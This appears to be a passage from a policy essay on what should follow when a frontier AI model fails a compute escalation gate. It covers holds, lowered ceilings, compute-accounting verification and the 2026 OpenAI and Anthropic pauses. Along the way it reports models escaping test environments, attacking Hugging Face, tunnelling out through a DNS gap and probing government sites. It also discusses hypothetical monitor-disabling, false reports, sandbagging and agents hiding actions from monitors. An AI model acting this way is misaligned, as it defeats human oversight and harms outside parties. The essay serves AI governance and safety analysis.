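# What happens when a frontier AI model fails a compute escalation gate

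## Gates, ceilings and what counts as a failure

A compute escalation gate is an evaluation that must be passed before larger AI training runs are permitted. Such gates are part of some plans for restarting frontier AI development, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose models, after a halt. Under these plans, regulators or the developers themselves set a ceiling on the computing that may go into any one model. Developers train up to the ceiling, evaluators examine the result, and the ceiling rises only if the evaluation justifies the next step. Failing must substantially change what the developer does next, or the gate is only a formality.

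### Why the ceiling counts operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a single Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 of these chips about a year.

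A training run's FLOP count is useful to a regulator because it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts data, and better prediction tends to come with broader abilities. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a data centre operator can check it without seeing the developer's code. Most importantly for a ceiling, anyone with the plan for a training run can estimate its FLOP before there is a model to test.

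Existing laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government about models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither rule limited the size of a training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) attributes the popularity of such thresholds mainly to how easily they identify potentially dangerous systems early, if imperfectly. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as this first filter, and would use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. A gate also combines compute and evaluations, but it forbids training beyond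 a set number of operations, and an evaluation determines whether that limit changes.

Compute has two weaknesses as a measure of capability, and both matter after a model fails a gate. The first is that algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Effective compute corrects for this by adjusting the raw figure so that equal values mean roughly equal capability, but it is much harder to measure. The second is post-training, the work developers do on a model after the main training run (pretraining). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They would still leave post-training compute out of the count because in 2024 it was usually around 1% of the pretraining total. The AI Act's recitals would include it.

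### A stepped restart

Suppose a plan sets three ceilings, at 3×10^25, 10^26 and 3×10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so each step between ceilings equals roughly ten months of growth at that pace. Developers have already trained models at 3×10^25 FLOP and passed the gate for 10^26. One of them now trains a model, M, with 10^26 FLOP and submits it to the gate for 3×10^26, which M fails.

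The evaluators have examined M, but they are judging a successor that nobody has trained. M could be safe enough to use and still fail, because safeguards that are only just enough for M leave no margin for a model with three times the compute. Refusing the next step leaves M's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on the developer's servers, and anyone with a copy can still run it. If post-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, a ceiling that counts only pretraining lets the developer improve M by more than the refused step would have.

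The response to the failure may be decided afterwards or set by a rule fixed beforehand. The default is what happens if nobody makes a further decision. A waiver is a decision to set the default aside in a particular case. A retry is a second attempt at the same gate, with M or a changed model.

No developer is yet bound by a series of gated compute ceilings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has drafted an international agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out another route, and OpenAI paused training of its own in 2026, but none of these has created such a system. The main commitment on record in the United States is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,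 says the accord formalises self-regulation, calling for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and referring only vaguely to future laws. When Anthropic published figures on its own pace of development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said they would change "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier". According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described to employees three proposals that the industry has discussed.

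### Pachocki's common limits

The proposal that comes closest to a gate is the work of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, suggested limits that developers would measure partly by perplexity. This is a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for a text of N tokens the logarithm of the perplexity is

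log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Good predictions make the number small. Researchers also call it the pretraining loss, since pretraining consists of driving it down. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives the range for OpenAI's own models, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between roughly 0.7 and 0.68, and admits that he does not know what they will be.

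*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the key passage. In it, Pachocki proposes that by the time models at that level first come into use, developers should agree on how to evaluate them and how to probe their safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Developers should also commit to common limits, and not cross the first until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He hopes that further limits would follow, each with its own requirement.

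Altman endorsed the idea at once. But as Stanciuc points out, Pachocki does not say how high the first limit would be or when it would start. When critics raised problems with the metric, defenders of the essay replied that it was not yet a specific proposal.

Pachocki also doesn't explain what follows if the milestone is missed. Read literally, his wording implies a hold, because developers may not cross the limit "until" they reach the milestone. The hold would apply only to future models, so a model already at the limit would stay in use with the same users, tools and number of copies. The scheme also has no deadline, and no one is responsible for declaring whether the milestone has been met. Because the milestone is for the whole field, nobody ever fails it, and research that isn't finished by 2027 may still be finished in 2028. M, in contrast, fails on a particular day, and its developer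 has to do something about it right away.

Most of the argument since November has been about the metric, and much of it applies to compute as well. Perplexity reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. In a post that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit, though an adjustment could fix this.

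The neglect of post-training is harder to fix. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems or writing working code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would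 have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also expects that companies facing a limit only on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misaligned behaviour may be greater. He also thinks a developer could make its model's measured loss worse with almost no effect on the model's capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share that last worry in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. This also counts against gates, since a gate may well depend on a document of that sort.

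Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Either of the first two can go wrong without the other, and a gate that reports only "pass" or "fail" wouldn't show which one did.

### Three kinds of failure

M's evaluation could fall short in at least three ways, which differ in what evaluators know after each result and in what would have to change before M's developer could reasonably try again. The distinction does not come from an existing rule.

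M may fail because it has a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. For example, it might be able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and the developer might have no reliable way to stop customers from using it for that. The test has worked in this case, because evaluators know what M can do. The shortfall lies outside the weights, in the filters, access checks and protection against theft. Restricting M deals with the immediate danger, and holding the ceiling keeps the developer from training a stronger model before the safeguards are ready. A retry with M unchanged makes sense here, provided that the new safeguards are adequate for a model of 3×10^26 FLOP as well as for M. Restriction is weakest against theft, because a stolen copy runs without the developer's filters. The more harm the capability could do, the more a restriction depends on very good security.

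If M instead fails because of misaligned behaviour, such as switching off a monitor during the evaluation and then giving a false account of it, tighter rules for customers would miss much of the problem. The developer's own staff may be using M to write code and run experiments, possibly for M's successor. The cause is presumably in training, and developers can sometimes find it. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which its models train, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A developer that finds such a flaw can fix it and train again. Training M out of the behaviour is less reassuring, because M may learn to hide it. The implications for the ceiling are less clear. If the models at 3×10^25 FLOP trained in the same environments, they may have the same fault, which is a reason to re-examine that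 earlier step and to doubt that smaller runs would fix the problem.

The test may also be inconclusive or invalid. M may have recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour, the evaluators may have had too little access, or the test software may have broken. The evaluators then have no new evidence about M, good or bad. Pachocki expects this to happen more often as models improve, with today's alignment audits working less well and models becoming more aware of evaluation and training. An inconclusive result has to count as a failure, or developers would benefit from bad tests, but the response should be mild. A hold is appropriate because no one has made the case for the next step, and the test should be repaired. Deleting M would prevent the evaluators from examining it again, and harsh penalties would give evaluators and developers a reason not to report faulty tests.

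In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that a method is unlikely to be found soon. If he is right, tests at every gate would usually be inconclusive, and a hold meant as a short delay for repairs could last indefinitely. Supporters of gates could answer that a hold should continue while the evidence is missing, but they would then have to expect steady pressure for waivers.

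The kinds of failure can also be hard to tell apart. If M does worse on a hacking test than its general ability would predict, it may have held back on purpose, which would be misaligned behaviour, or the test may be poor. The developer has an interest in blaming the test, so a scheme that attaches different consequences to different failures needs a rule for results that nobody can classify.

The fallbacks themselves act on different things. Stopping future runs leaves M running, and deleting M does not stop anyone from training its replacement.

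| Fallback | What it acts on | In the case of M |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Future training runs | The ceiling stays at 10^26 FLOP |
| Step back | Future training runs | The ceiling falls to 3×10^25 FLOP |
| Restrict | The existing model | M remains, with limits on its users, uses and tools |
| Delete or seal | Copies of the weights | The developer destroys every copy of M, or stores M so that no single party can run it |

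## Holding at the current ceiling: what stops and what continues

Under the narrowest reading, a hold after M's failure only stops the developer from starting the refused run of 3×10^26 FLOP. The developer keeps M, its chips and its staff, and may use them for anything else. A hold can also be broader, and how much it slows the developer depends on which of six activities it covers: new pretraining, reinforcement learning on an existing model, evaluation runs, internal use, public deployment and safety research.

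### The six activities

If new pretraining continues under the old ceiling, the developer can train as many 10^26 FLOP models as its chips allow, and each can use what the developer's researchers have learned since M. Banning these runs would prevent this, but it would also keep the developer from training a replacement that doesn't have the fault that made M fail.

Reinforcement learning improves the same model that failed the gate, and Kaplan's figures suggest that pausing only pretraining may leave the faster source of progress running. Accidents are also more likely during reinforcement learning, because the model practises on real tools and runs its own code. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

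Evaluation runs have to continue in some form, because nobody can find out whether the developer has repaired M without them. But they also carry risks. OpenAI's most serious incident of the summer began during a test, and two months later the company stopped evaluations along with training.

Internal use, which is easy to overlook, lets M help design the successor that the developer may not yet train. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference (running a trained model) that serves outside customers from inference that feeds a more complex training programme inside the company.

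A hold could restrict internal use without ending it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post for the AI Futures Project, suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a shorter wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try 14 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a case in which the company paused all internal access to a model trained for long tasks, after finding failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI built new evaluations and monitoring from what it had learned, then restored limited access.

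If the developer keeps its public service running, customers keep access to their current models and the developer keeps its income. Keeping M available is tolerable if it failed the gate because a test was inconclusive, but much less so if customers could use it to break into computers. Rival companies can also train models on M's answers (distillation), so keeping M on sale can speed up developers who are not under the hold.

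Few people would want a hold to stop safety research, since that research may be the only way to end the hold. But safety research often requires running M, and sometimes further training. Its results can also make a model more capable. A method that gets M to follow instructions more reliably makes M a better product, so a developer under a hold would have an incentive to describe as much of its work as possible as safety research.

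### The holds of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily held back frontier work in 2026, but none of these holds followed a failed compute gate. They are useful mainly as evidence of what a company stops when it sets its own terms.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model escaped an OpenAI test environment and reached the open internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), they broke into the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, which they targeted as a possible source of material for completing the test. OpenAI immediately imposed a narrow pause on frontier model inference in its research clusters, covering any run that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet.

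OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes what happened next. The company soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI made those decisions itself and named no outside body that reviewed them.

A second hold, which began in early August, came closer to a failed gate. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, another unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and told the White House, which described the notice as voluntary (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing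 cyber capabilities*, 2026).

An assessment led to a pause that a written policy had called for in advance, which is how a gate's default would work. But the threshold was a level of hacking ability, with no compute ceiling attached. OpenAI also wrote the policy, made the assessment and kept the power to decide when work could continue.

The 18 August post added two larger measures. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller training runs and evaluations had tested the safeguards and provided "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI did not give a date for that run or say how much evidence would be enough.

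Much other work continued, including some training and evaluation of Astra that already met the new security standard. Many other Astra and cybersecurity workloads remained paused until they could meet it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first. That order makes sense for any hold because it prioritizes the work that could justify lifting the hold.

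The new rules also specified when staff had to stop a run. If monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams had to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. This is a warning for any plan that relies on holds, since even a developer that wants to stop a run may not manage to do so promptly.

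OpenAI then announced its broadest hold, covering training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. The announcement came within hours of OpenAI's disclosures on 25 September that agents had misbehaved on government websites, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to those disclosures. OpenAI's incident report links it to the escape of 20 September. The company planned to resume work after it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, or, in the words of its statement, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to need further pauses. It would not resume training the model that escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment instead.

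Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape and less than a week after the announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tested its defences by setting teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and that it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that reinforcement learning and internal use both restarted, now with no internet access during frontier training. Reuters did not report whether the restart included the large run on hold since August.

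Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them.

OpenAI set the terms for resuming, ran the tests and judged the results. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year that did not assess the September pause. They had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not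 verified the fixes. Their review suggests that outside evaluators need access after the repairs as well as before them.

By contrast, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) includes the full passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. As with OpenAI's largest run, there is no public measure of how much progress would be enough.

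The delay applies to pretraining and not to the rest of Anthropic's research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026), and customers keep the current models (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). On its own, the delay is close to the narrow hold in M's case, where the developer may not start the next big run but may do everything else. Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following. These moves may slow the company more than the six-week delay, since those researchers would otherwise have been improving current models or preparing the next one.

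Anthropic held pretraining, while OpenAI's measures applied mainly to reinforcement learning and the use of tools. Neither approach would cover everything M's developer could do after a failure. The holds are also short compared with the steps between ceilings in M's plan, each of which represents about ten months of growth in training compute. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted two weeks and at most eleven days, and Anthropic's is due to last at least six weeks. Holds of this length show that a company can stop for urgent repairs, but they are much weaker evidence that one would wait most of a year for a research problem to be solved.

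Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Amodei has since asked for something more predictable too. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

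### How an outsider could check

Under StanislavKrym's post, a reader named Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell if Anthropic's delay was real. The company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but a regulator could hardly rely on it to enforce a gate. Verifying the delay would require someone outside Anthropic to know how the company used its chips in December.

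The crudest check is whether the chips are off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably rely on this check, with inspectors and satellites monitoring closed data centres, because subtler tools aren't ready to deploy. A United Nations paper (2025) gave a more optimistic assessment, listing the split of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify already or in the near future. The two views are compatible if the methods exist but nobody has yet made them reliable enough for a treaty.

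Lifland and colleagues propose a way to stop training with the chips still on. Regulators would set a minimum external inference allocation, the share of a company's compute that must go to serving customers:

external inference share = chip-hours spent serving outside customers ÷ all chip-hours

If the minimum share of compute for serving customers is 100%, none is left for training. Auditors would add up the company's chip-hours, match them to customers' requests and check whether any were left over. They would not have to judge what a run was for or whether it was dangerous.

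The word "external" is essential because reinforcement learning also uses inference, with the model generating enormous numbers of attempts at practice problems. If any kind of inference satisfied the rule, the developer could keep improving M.

Requiring 100% for external inference stops far more than is needed to hold back M's successor. It shuts down evaluations, internal use and safety research along with training, so M's developer could not do the work that might let M pass. Lifland and colleagues treat it as a stopgap. Their next option requires perhaps 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would still not have to decide what counts as safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, and its competitors could use anything there that made models more capable.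 The government would measure the companies' best models and adjust the percentages.

Both options depend on an honest count of compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit short of switching the chips off needs one, including limits that do not mention compute. Otherwise a company could comply on the chips that auditors can see and do the forbidden work on others. Under this proposal, companies would regularly report how they divide their compute, and outside auditors would check the reports.

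*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for its compute. The company logs every workload's chip-hours in a database, along with details such as the type of work, the user, the chip and the model. It then sorts the hours into capabilities research and other uses, and publishes the totals. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra safeguards could let auditors keep the error to about 6%.

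A 6% error could still be large for a hold. Suppose it means that a company could hide 6% of its total compute, and that M's developer has the equivalent of a million A100 chips. The developer could then hide the equivalent of 60,000 chips, enough to complete the refused run of 3×10^26 FLOP in about six months at the rate Heim and Koessler give for the A100. The error is also slightly larger than the 5% that the 70/25 split leaves free. Checks of this kind would expose a company that ignored the hold and trained at full speed, but they could miss one that trained slowly on a small share of its chips.

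Cryptography could make the customer side of the count harder to fake. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. Its developers suggest that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. Under a hold, the proofs could confirm that the chips serving customers were running a permitted model, but not what undeclared chips were doing.

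Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification establishes that the monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models, for example by recomputing a sample of the outputs. Training verification checks that a training run obeys a limit, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui thinks training verification is probably harder, but warns against putting most of the field's effort into inference alone.

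A narrow hold is less drastic than a complete stop to training but harder to verify. M's developer may still train at 10^26 FLOP, so an inspector who finds a training run under way has to establish that it will stop there and that the developer won't later combine several permitted runs into one forbidden run. Regulators might therefore have to begin with a broader hold than the failure calls for and narrow it as their tools improve. *AI 2040: Plan A* has a similar order, with inference-only checks first and verified training afterwards.

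How well these methods work also depends on who is being inspected. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. A company that has agreed to a hold and wants to show that it is complying is a much easier case.

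### Whether holds cost too much to last

AI chips lose value even when idle, so a long hold could be expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. If 10,000 chips stand idle for six weeks, their owner loses about 10 million chip-hours, or roughly $10 million for every dollar it costs to rent a chip for an hour. If the chips are A100s, the lost computing is about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, or 11% of M's training run. A developer with a million idle chips would lose a hundred times as much.

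Lost time may matter more to the company. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If each week of a hold uses up part of a company's lead, the pressure to end it will grow whether or not anyone has repaired the fault. After the news of Anthropic's delay, its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But investors were reacting to a short delay that the company had chosen, eleven days after its stock market debut, and might be less relaxed about an open-ended one imposed after a failure.

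Supporters of pacing reply that a hold need not leave chips idle. IFP, a think tank, proposes that when AI research crosses a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to shift compute and staff from the risky work to uses such as serving customers and developing new applications. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company without pacing spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. With pacing, that share falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company still pays for its chips, but most of them earn money, and the public gets more use out of existing models.

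The reply is convincing about the hardware, provided that customers want the extra capacity, but it doesn't remove the fear of losing ground to a rival that keeps training. The extra income can also pay for more chips, so the developer may be able to train its next model faster after the hold than before it. Safety work can also use some of the freed compute. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

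The developer would also have to decide which model to offer. If M failed because customers could use it to attack software, using the spare chips to serve M would spread the danger the gate had detected. The developer could offer an older model instead, though it might have to charge less.

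## Lowering the ceiling: to stop drift and to undo an earlier step

A hold keeps the ceiling at 10^26 FLOP, but the capability of models trained at that ceiling keeps rising as algorithms improve. After M fails, a regulator might lower the ceiling to offset this drift, or to undo an earlier increase that the failure has shown to be a mistake.

### How long a fixed ceiling lasts

Suppose that better algorithms divide the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at a ceiling of C FLOP is worth as much as a run of

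C × g^t

would have been on the day the regulator set the ceiling. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about 6. M failed the gate for 3×10^26 FLOP, three times the current ceiling, and 6^t reaches 3 after 0.61 years. About seven months into a hold, the developer could therefore train a model within the rules that is roughly as capable as the one the gate had blocked.

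To keep effective compute constant, the regulator has to divide the ceiling by g^t. If g is 6, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP has to fall to about 1.7×10^25 FLOP after one year, which is below the lowest of the three ceilings in M's plan.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three lower estimates of g. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025. The third estimate, about 3, comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Counting only open models and removing the fall in hardware prices reduces that factor to about 3. This estimate reflects the cost of running models, so it is only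 indirect evidence about training.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Time until a threefold step is used up | Ceiling after one year that keeps effective compute at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 3.3×10^25 |
| 4 | 9.5 months | 2.5×10^25 |
| 6 | 7.4 months | 1.7×10^25 |
| 10 | 5.7 months | 1.0×10^25 |

If the regulator misjudges the efficiency gain, it will set the ceiling too low or too high. Suppose it cuts the ceiling sixfold over a year. If the true efficiency gain is threefold, developers lose half their effective compute. If it is tenfold, their effective compute still grows by two thirds.

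The ceiling may also slow the gains from new algorithms, because many of them help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26, so the new algorithms appear to be about three times as efficient. But if the company uses the new algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP, the old ones could match the result with 2.5×10^25, so the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. A regulator who keeps compute fixed should use the smaller figure. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, given how companies probably measure their progress.

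AI's own contribution to research, by contrast, raises g. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson writes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing for experiments, though one could still appear later. If the sixfold estimate includes none of this speed-up, g would be 36, and the threefold step would last less than four months.

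### Checking the estimate against pretraining loss

At first, OpenAI's loss figures make a sixfold gain look far too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

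A regulator can't infer g directly from these slopes. Over a short range, scaling laws imply that loss falls by about the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor. If the slow slope reflected a sixfold gain each year, the steep one would imply a gain of 6^7.1, or more than 300,000-fold a year. No one has suggested a gain that large, so the slow slope can't measure the same sixfold gain.

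The likely explanation is that loss missed most of the earlier progress, which came largely from post-training. A separate problem is that the steep slope may reflect more computing as well as better algorithms. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation. If gw is right, much of the acceleration was a one-time catch-up.

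Measures of overall capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from a METR note of 5 December. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

The loss figures therefore neither confirm nor overturn the sixfold estimate, but they suggest that a schedule of cuts based on loss would have been badly wrong in early 2026. Capability trends also change speed. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

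A regulator who wanted to cancel drift would have to remeasure g every few months. Most of the data would have to come from developers, who would have a reason to report slow progress because a high g would lower their ceiling. Auditors would need to see enough of the training runs to check the developers' figures.

### Progress that a lower ceiling may miss

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used under 10^26 operations, and Kaplan repeated the figure in his post the same day. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these models included some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable,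 could have used more, because the claim is only about "most" models.

M's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would thus have allowed most of Anthropic's releases that year. Even a step back to 3×10^25 might still allow some of them, since many used considerably less than 10^26. A regulator who lowers the ceiling without knowing how much compute developers currently use could announce a large cut that has very little effect.

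backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, would let developers share algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. The better the algorithms, the smaller the clusters that inspectors have to find. M's training run needed the equivalent of 10,000 A100 chips for a year, but after two years of sixfold gains, fewer than 300 would do.

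Capability can also change a great deal when pretraining hardly does. Faisal reports that Kaplan found this in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan thinks a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but doesn't limit how capable it can become.

The same problem applies to a ceiling that counts only pretraining operations, and lowering it would make the problem worse. Lowering it from 10^26 to 3×10^25 FLOP would free 7×10^25 operations per model, which the developer could shift to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warns developers may do. If M failed because of a fault in its reinforcement learning, the lower ceiling would push its developer towards the kind of training that caused the failure.

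The gains from reinforcement learning are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on most of its measures, but none on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. A single value of g could therefore understate progress on the tasks that developers train models on most, which might include the dangerous ones.

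Counting every training operation, including reinforcement learning, would close the most obvious gap. The count would still miss gains from reinforcement learning that uses less compute or works better, so the regulator would also need capability tests. Kaplan proposes embedding outside auditors in the companies to check such measurements on models that the public can't use.

### When an earlier pass was a mistake

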